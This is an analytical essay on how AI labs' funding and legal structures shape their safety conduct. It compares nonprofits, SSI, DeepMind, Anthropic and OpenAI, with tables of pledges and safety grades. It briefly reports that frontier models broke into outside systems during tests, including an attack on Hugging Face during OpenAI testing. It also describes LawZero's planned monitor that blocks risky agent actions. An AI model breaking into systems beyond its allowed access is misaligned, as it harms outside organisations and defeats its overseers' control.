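The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their models, but some Chinese developers do. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from 2025 that has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. Its developer trained it on 23 trillion tokens (fragments of text), compared with 6.1 trillion for Olmo 3.1, an updated version of Ai2's model. That implies roughly four times as much computation.

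Ai2 has stayed closer to the companies' smaller models. In March 2025 it released what Ai2 (2025) called the first fully open model to outperform GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that OpenAI had launched eight months earlier. Ai2 has also worked on a model with 405 billion parameters, but its starting point was a model that Meta had trained and released. Ai2's latest releases are small, with five models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters on 30 November 2026 and a research agent with 4 billion the next day.

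### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had not released GPT-3, and the volunteers wanted a similar model that anyone could examine, partly because they thought independent safety researchers needed one.

EleutherAI had almost no money, so it relied on donated computing, first from Google and then from the cloud company CoreWeave. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It became a formal nonprofit in 2023, with support from companies including Hugging Face, Stability AI and Canva.

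EleutherAI has since moved further from the frontier. In June 2025 it and its partners released two 7-billion-parameter models trained only on public domain or openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size. EleutherAI wanted to find out whether a developer could build a decent model without unlicensed copyrighted text. A company competing for customers has little reason to run that experiment, and the result was useful even though the models were two years behind.

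### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, an influential AI researcher, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) promised to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". According to The Decoder, Bengio told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions.

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. It could supervise AI agents: it would estimate the probability that a proposed action is harmful and block the action if that probability is too high. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". In July LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design, but LawZero still has to show that a large working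 system behaves as the mathematics predicts.

Bengio's laboratory started with 15 staff and about $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In September 2026, about three months before that money was due to run out, Canada and Germany agreed to provide up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), equal to less than three days of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

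LawZero may not need to match OpenAI, because it wants to supervise other developers' agents instead of selling its own. But a monitor that is much less capable than the agent it supervises might miss a harmful plan. LawZero says it needs the new computing power to pursue its research at scale, so a lack of computing power can limit even a nonprofit that works only on safety.

### What replaces investors

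None of these donors can demand a share of the profits, but they can decide what to pay for next.

| Source of support | Example | What the funder may want |
|---|---|---|
| A rich founder | Paul Allen, and now a $3.1 billion fund created under his instructions | Work on the founder's favourite problems |
| Foundations | Grants to LawZero from Open Philanthropy and the Gates Foundation | Results in the foundation's own field |
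| Governments | Up to C$300 million for LawZero; $75 million for Ai2 | National strength in AI |
| Companies that donate computing | NVIDIA's $77 million contribution to Ai2 | More demand for their products |

The best evidence of donor pressure comes from Ai2. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, which was set up on Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire in March 2026 that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building general-purpose models. A spokesperson said only that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

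That month Ai2 lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, who wanted to work on the largest models. Microsoft hired him along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two leading researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead the Olmo project. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether such work was the best use of donors' money.

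Hilf's question is reasonable. If the fund had given Ai2 its entire $3.1 billion, the money would have covered about 33 days of OpenAI's spending in 2025. The same fund is supporting a project to design useful proteins and genetic switches with AI. *Seattle researchers want AI to design biology beyond nature* (Clarridge, 2026) reports that the project's total budget is $95 million, which could achieve much more in biology than in a race with OpenAI. Still, a charity with no shareholders changed direction at least partly because its funders wanted something else.

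Governments have their own aims too. LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures" (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*), yet two governments may now supply most of its money. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help to ensure that AI was built "on Canadian terms". LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its computers in Canada with Canadian companies. Under their wider agreement on AI, the two countries also aim to speed up research and commercialisation. There is no sign that either government has tried to influence LawZero's findings, and having two government funders makes it less dependent on one election. But LawZero could find it awkward to conclude that a Canadian or German company's AI is unsafe.

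Companies that donate computing often benefit from the work. NVIDIA supplied about half of a $152 million, five-year project at Ai2, partly as its own systems and software. It has also donated computing to LawZero. More open models mean more researchers and businesses that need chips to run them, so NVIDIA gains even if Ai2 earns nothing. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop a climate tool from one of Google's weather models (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The public will also benefit because Ai2 will publish the training code, but Google chose which model to build on.

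Some foundation money also depends on the AI companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The next wave of such money depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. A watchdog funded this way can still criticise one company, but its donors will have less to give if the whole industry slows.

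Donors generally put less pressure on a laboratory than investors do. They do not profit when it releases a model too early, and a laboratory with several donors can keep operating if it loses one. EleutherAI and Ai2 have both drawn support from governments, companies and philanthropists. However, they must keep asking for money, and no donor has offered enough to build a leading model.

### Safe Superintelligence

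Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI would have no customers or release dates. The founders said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model left its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

But SSI is a for-profit company. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Alphabet and NVIDIA were reportedly among the investors. Investors at that valuation expect SSI to become worth much more, and they can profit only if it sells a product, is acquired or lists on the stock market.

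Waiting also increases the amount SSI's investors will expect back. If those who put in $2 billion want a return of 20% a year, their shares would need to be worth about $5 billion after five years and $12.4 billion after ten. SSI can ignore them while it has cash, but it will have to satisfy them when it needs more money or has something to sell. SSI plans for its first product to be the most powerful technology it ever builds. The pressure to release it would therefore be strongest when caution mattered most, and SSI's directors would need both the legal power and the will to resist.

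An ordinary AI company faces commercial pressure with every model. This may do more damage over time, but it also gives the company practice, because it learns from customers how its safeguards fail while its models are still fairly weak. SSI would have had much less such experience.

Sutskever seems to have come to share part of this concern. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, so that people could see what it could do. SSI had originally promised to sell nothing before superintelligence, but he now treated this as a preference. He still liked being free of daily competition, but said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time and because it would be valuable for the public to experience powerful AI. Asked how SSI would make money, he said it was concentrating on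 research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

He also argued that SSI's $3 billion compared better with its rivals' research budgets than it seemed, because the rivals use much of their computing to serve customers and spread their staff across many products. That is a fair point, but those products also bring in revenue and attract investors, while SSI has to fund its work from what it has raised. SSI also still had to compete for talent. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and after SSI refused, Gross left to join Meta.

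### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to secure their independence when they sold the London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind needed money and computers, but as part of the deal its founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The Economist's sister magazine, *1843*, reported in 2019 that a separate agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Google never revealed who sat on the board.

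For several years DeepMind's founders sought more independence from Google. One idea was to become a company without shareholders, a legal form that many British charities use. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's leaders had told their staff the month before. A council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

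Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, but almost all of its revenue came from other parts of the group. Google would have been giving up control of a laboratory it had paid for just as the work became valuable. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google owned the technology and the computers.

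DeepMind's founders had been in a much better position before the sale, when Facebook was also interested and Google had to win them over. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, settled who would control their company before they sold shares to the public. DeepMind had also always been an ordinary company, so it had no attorneys general to object on its behalf, as OpenAI's nonprofit did.

Charity-like status might not have changed much for DeepMind. An independent DeepMind would still have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Google was the obvious source. It would have depended on Google much as OpenAI did on Microsoft.

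Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and the combined group now builds Google's commercial models. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, in an announcement co-written by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google also funded AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. DeepMind has given scientists free access to AlphaFold's predictions since 2021. Google could afford to give them away, but DeepMind could not have done so if Google had refused.

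### What a small laboratory can do

A nonprofit could legally build a leading model, but it would struggle to raise the money it would need every year. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion could pay for almost five years of spending at OpenAI's 2025 rate, but that wealth comes from a company that sells products. A government could also pay, though it would probably want control.

Many useful kinds of research do not require a leading model. To study how a model acquires an ability, researchers need its training data and versions saved during training, which companies rarely release. EleutherAI released both for its Pythia models in 2023. The largest has only 12 billion parameters, but Ai2 still calls the series "very useful". Other researchers have used Ai2's models to find gaps in medical knowledge and to trace where a model's reasoning comes from. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's models,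 told Turing Post that open models allow a kind of exploration that "companies can't really nurture".

Small models can also help with safety. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with the usual safeguards did, and lost no general ability. Any developer can copy the method, but only a company with a larger model can test whether it still works at that size. Anthropic justifies being at the frontier by arguing that some dangers appear only there.

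Evaluation suits nonprofits because an evaluator that doesn't sell a rival product is easier to trust. It is also fairly cheap, as Redwood's $36 million grant suggests. The main difficulty is access, since a company can usually decide which outsiders test its unreleased models and what they may publish. A law requiring access would help these organisations more than a larger grant.

Open models are harder to sustain. Ai2 can offer researchers and small businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers, but it will have to replace its models as they fall behind. Openness is also risky because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The risk is small for a model with 2 billion parameters but could be serious for one that rivals the best. A nonprofit that stays small avoids most of this danger, but it also has no leading model that it could choose to withhold.

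## Do differently structured AI companies behave differently?

No nonprofit laboratory has a model that competes with the best, so any comparison of conduct at the frontier must be between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs) with extra protection for their missions. Meta is an ordinary company, as is Google DeepMind's parent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI registered as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month. It gave up that status about a year later.

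When safety became expensive, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly behaved like the other three companies, although they should have behaved differently if legal form matters. Anthropic has made a few costly decisions that its rivals have not clearly matched, but its legal form may not be the reason.

### The AI Now study

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Its author, Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compared the structure and conduct of three developers with different legal forms (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). Lévesque concludes that all three "move to the beat of the market" and resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

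The abstract of Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026) also claims, more modestly, that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions. One contrary case would refute the claim about "any" tension, but the more modest claim could still be true after several, as long as special structures did not reliably change what companies do. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, although they also give shareholders and regulators new ways to hold companies to their word.

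### The record so far

The evidence in the table comes mainly from three sources. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers events up to 3 June 2026. Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes the company's latest decisions. The Indian Express reported Google's security incident in September 2026.

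| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause alone | Dropped, February 2026 | Weakened or dropped by June 2026 | Weakened or dropped by June 2026 | Weakened or dropped by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Delays for safety | Training of next model, at least six weeks, November 2026 | Two release delays, disclosed May 2026; some training paused, August 2026 | None known | None known | Amodei; Not For Private Gain |
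| Models broke into outside systems during tests | Yes, known by September 2026 | Yes, July 2026 | Yes, reported September 2026 | Yes, known by September 2026 | Not For Private Gain; The Indian Express |
| Military work | Lost a Pentagon contract by refusing unrestricted use, by June 2026 | Has a Pentagon contract, September 2026 | Dropped its pledge against weapons work, February 2025 | Reversed its ban between 2024 and 2026 | Future of Life Institute; Not For Private Gain |

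The table leaves out delays that the US government asked for, because an ordinary company would have come under the same pressure. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and that Anthropic restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a similar directive.

All four developers' models got into other organisations' systems during tests, so no legal form prevented this kind of accident. These incidents are weaker evidence of a company's priorities than the other rows, because a careful company can also misconfigure a test. The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's test is stronger evidence, because OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs and carried on.

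### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous, once included commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic dropped those commitments in February 2026, eight months before it filed its share prospectus. Its trust was already in place and did not prevent the change, whether or not the trustees tried to.

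The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some companies now made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a lasting replacement.

A developer could abandon a promise to pause for the sake of its mission, because pausing alone may let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a joint pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has agreed to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause.

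OpenAI now has two safety frameworks, and the one with legal force is weaker. Its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is voluntary. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice, and California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. Not For Private Gain found several promises in the voluntary framework that are missing from the enforceable one:

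- OpenAI will stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research.
- It will work with outsiders to test its models and safeguards. The newer document says only that it "may" seek outside input.
- It will apply the framework to models it uses internally. The newer document mostly covers models it has released, although the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

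Any company has a reason to respond like this to a law that punishes it for breaking its own promises, by putting the minimum in the enforceable document and keeping the ambitious promises voluntary. The older framework still seems to have some influence, since OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August. But OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached a critical level, and it had not done so when it decided that Astra's hacking ability was critical. It was working out the safeguards as it went along. The OpenAI Foundation's control did not prevent this, and it is unclear whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew.

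OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement is weaker evidence that its conduct changed. The wording of a company's mission also does not correspond to its legal structure. Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary company, says its mission is to build AI "responsibly", and Anthropic's charter uses the same word. OpenAI is the only one of the three controlled by a charity, and its mission now has no such word.

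### When Anthropic gave up money

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon contradicts Lévesque's claim that companies resolve every conflict in favour of money. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. OpenAI, whose directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, has its own Pentagon contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed that contract.

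Anthropic remained involved in military work after its refusal. During the US campaign against Iran, one strike reportedly killed about 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

The next exception came less than two weeks after Anthropic's listing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay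 and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic has also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

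These steps go further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait also works against the prospectus's core business plan of using AI to speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic is not stopping its other research. The 14-day wait would matter more. If it applied throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work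 by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would postpone those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

The dilution argument is about what a company will give up, but the forecast measures only the benefit to the public. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue even if it postponed dangerous AI by only two days. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic has not said what it expects to lose, and better security also protects its most valuable property from theft.

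Restraint may also benefit a company commercially, which makes it harder to treat as a sacrifice. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution helps Anthropic hire people and probably helps it sell to customers too, so a company interested only in profit might choose some of the same precautions.

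These decisions also don't show that Anthropic's structure works as intended. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could say no if commercial pressure conflicted with responsible development. In November nobody had to overrule management, because the chief executive chose to wait. Because the founders held 50.1% of the general votes, he did not have to worry about new shareholders removing him. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, an ordinary company, and could delay a model just as safely.

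### The case against Anthropic

Twelve days before Amodei announced the delay, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, even though the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

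CAIS's own announcement makes more specific charges. It cites the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February, and says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include people who want AI development to stop, people who want it to go faster, and Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift. Some signatories have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds no evidence for the charges.

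The charge about pause commitments is well founded. The later delay only partly answers it, because a voluntary pause does not commit the company to pausing when it would rather continue. The statement describes Anthropic and its rivals as being in the same race, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as different. It does not establish that Anthropic behaves worse than the others. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after his institute ranked Anthropic first for safety. The ranking and his signature are compatible if even the best developer is not safe enough.

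### Lobbying

Lobbying may reveal more about a company's priorities than a voluntary pause does. A developer that pauses alone can lose its lead, but a law would slow its rivals too, so competition is a weak reason to oppose one. But support for a law can also be self-interested, since a rich company might welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

Anthropic's record on AI regulation is mixed. Its draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted the government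 to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, including Anthropic's.

The Future of Life Institute has made the same criticism of lobbying by OpenAI, which a charity controls, and Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary company. In July, it advised both to bring their positions on public policy into line with their stated commitments to safety. It found a similar gap at xAI. OpenAI later asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law, but only after the Hugging Face attack.

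### Safety ratings

The latest edition of the AI Safety Index, from July 2026, offers the broadest comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. These are the results for the five American developers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
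| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The two developers with special structures came first and second. If legal form had nothing to do with the ranking, this would happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. The result is also slightly circular, since company structure is one of the index's governance indicators. Even without the governance grades, though, Anthropic would lead, and OpenAI would equal or beat Google DeepMind in every remaining area.

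Scores vary much more among the ordinary companies than between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI scores only 0.27 above Google DeepMind, which scores 1.36 above xAI. Something other than legal form must explain most of that range. For example, the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though an ordinary company is legally free to hire one.

Changes in the grades over time do not follow legal form either. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, after it became a PBC. Meta's rose from D to D+ with no change in its structure. xAI's fell from D to F about two years after it gave up its benefit status. These changes are small and may partly reflect the indicators the institute had added for military use and major incidents. The July grades predate the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's training delay.

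### What so few companies can show

Five companies are too few to separate the effects of legal form from those of their other differences. The most serious problem is that founders choose the structure, so their values could explain both the structure and the company's conduct. People who cared enough about safety to design Anthropic's trust might have refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed a training run even at an ordinary company.

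Comparing the same company before and after a change of structure partly avoids this problem. OpenAI is the best case, but its costs, competitors, products and many of its leaders changed along with its legal form. Its drift towards commercial goals was also well under way by 2022, when the nonprofit still had full legal control.

The companies also influence one another. If Anthropic's precautions shame Google into copying them, as Amodei claims, the two will look alike even though Anthropic's structure has done some good. When one developer drops a promise, its rivals can also feel free to drop theirs. In either case, simply comparing Anthropic with Google could miss much of what Anthropic's structure achieved or failed to achieve.

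All five developers compete for the same researchers, chip suppliers and customers. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that such groups threaten a mission more than shareholders do. If so, that would explain why structures designed to restrain shareholders have made so little visible difference.

Lévesque's explanation, the need for capital, fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits Google and Meta. Google and Meta can draw on large advertising profits, so they depend much less on the next funding round, yet they also weakened their pause pledges. They may have done so to serve their shareholders or because they feared falling behind. A frontier developer with no investors would help separate these causes, but none exists.

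If companies with special structures behave just like ordinary ones, that is consistent with profit diluting the mission, but it counts against the idea that a special structure can prevent this. Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite, that guardians will sacrifice too much profit. Nothing at OpenAI or Anthropic since 2023 supports that worry yet, because the known delays have lasted weeks or an undisclosed time and both companies have continued to raise very large sums.

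The argument that profit dilutes the mission would be stronger if developers tended to loosen their promises just before raising money or going public, and if those under less investor pressure kept similar promises for longer. It would be weaker if a frontier lab funded by a government or donors dropped the same promises at the same time as everyone else, because competition would then be the more likely cause. It would also be weaker if ordinary companies kept expensive promises as often as public benefit corporations did.

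The most informative case would be several developers discovering the same dangerous ability in their models within a few months. Outsiders could then compare who waited, for how long and who made the decision. If Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's SSC held back a major model against the chief executive's wishes, and kept holding it back after the share price fell, that would be much better evidence that special structures change behavior than a delay the chief executive had chosen. No such case is publicly known. OpenAI did not resist the SSC's two formal requests for delay.
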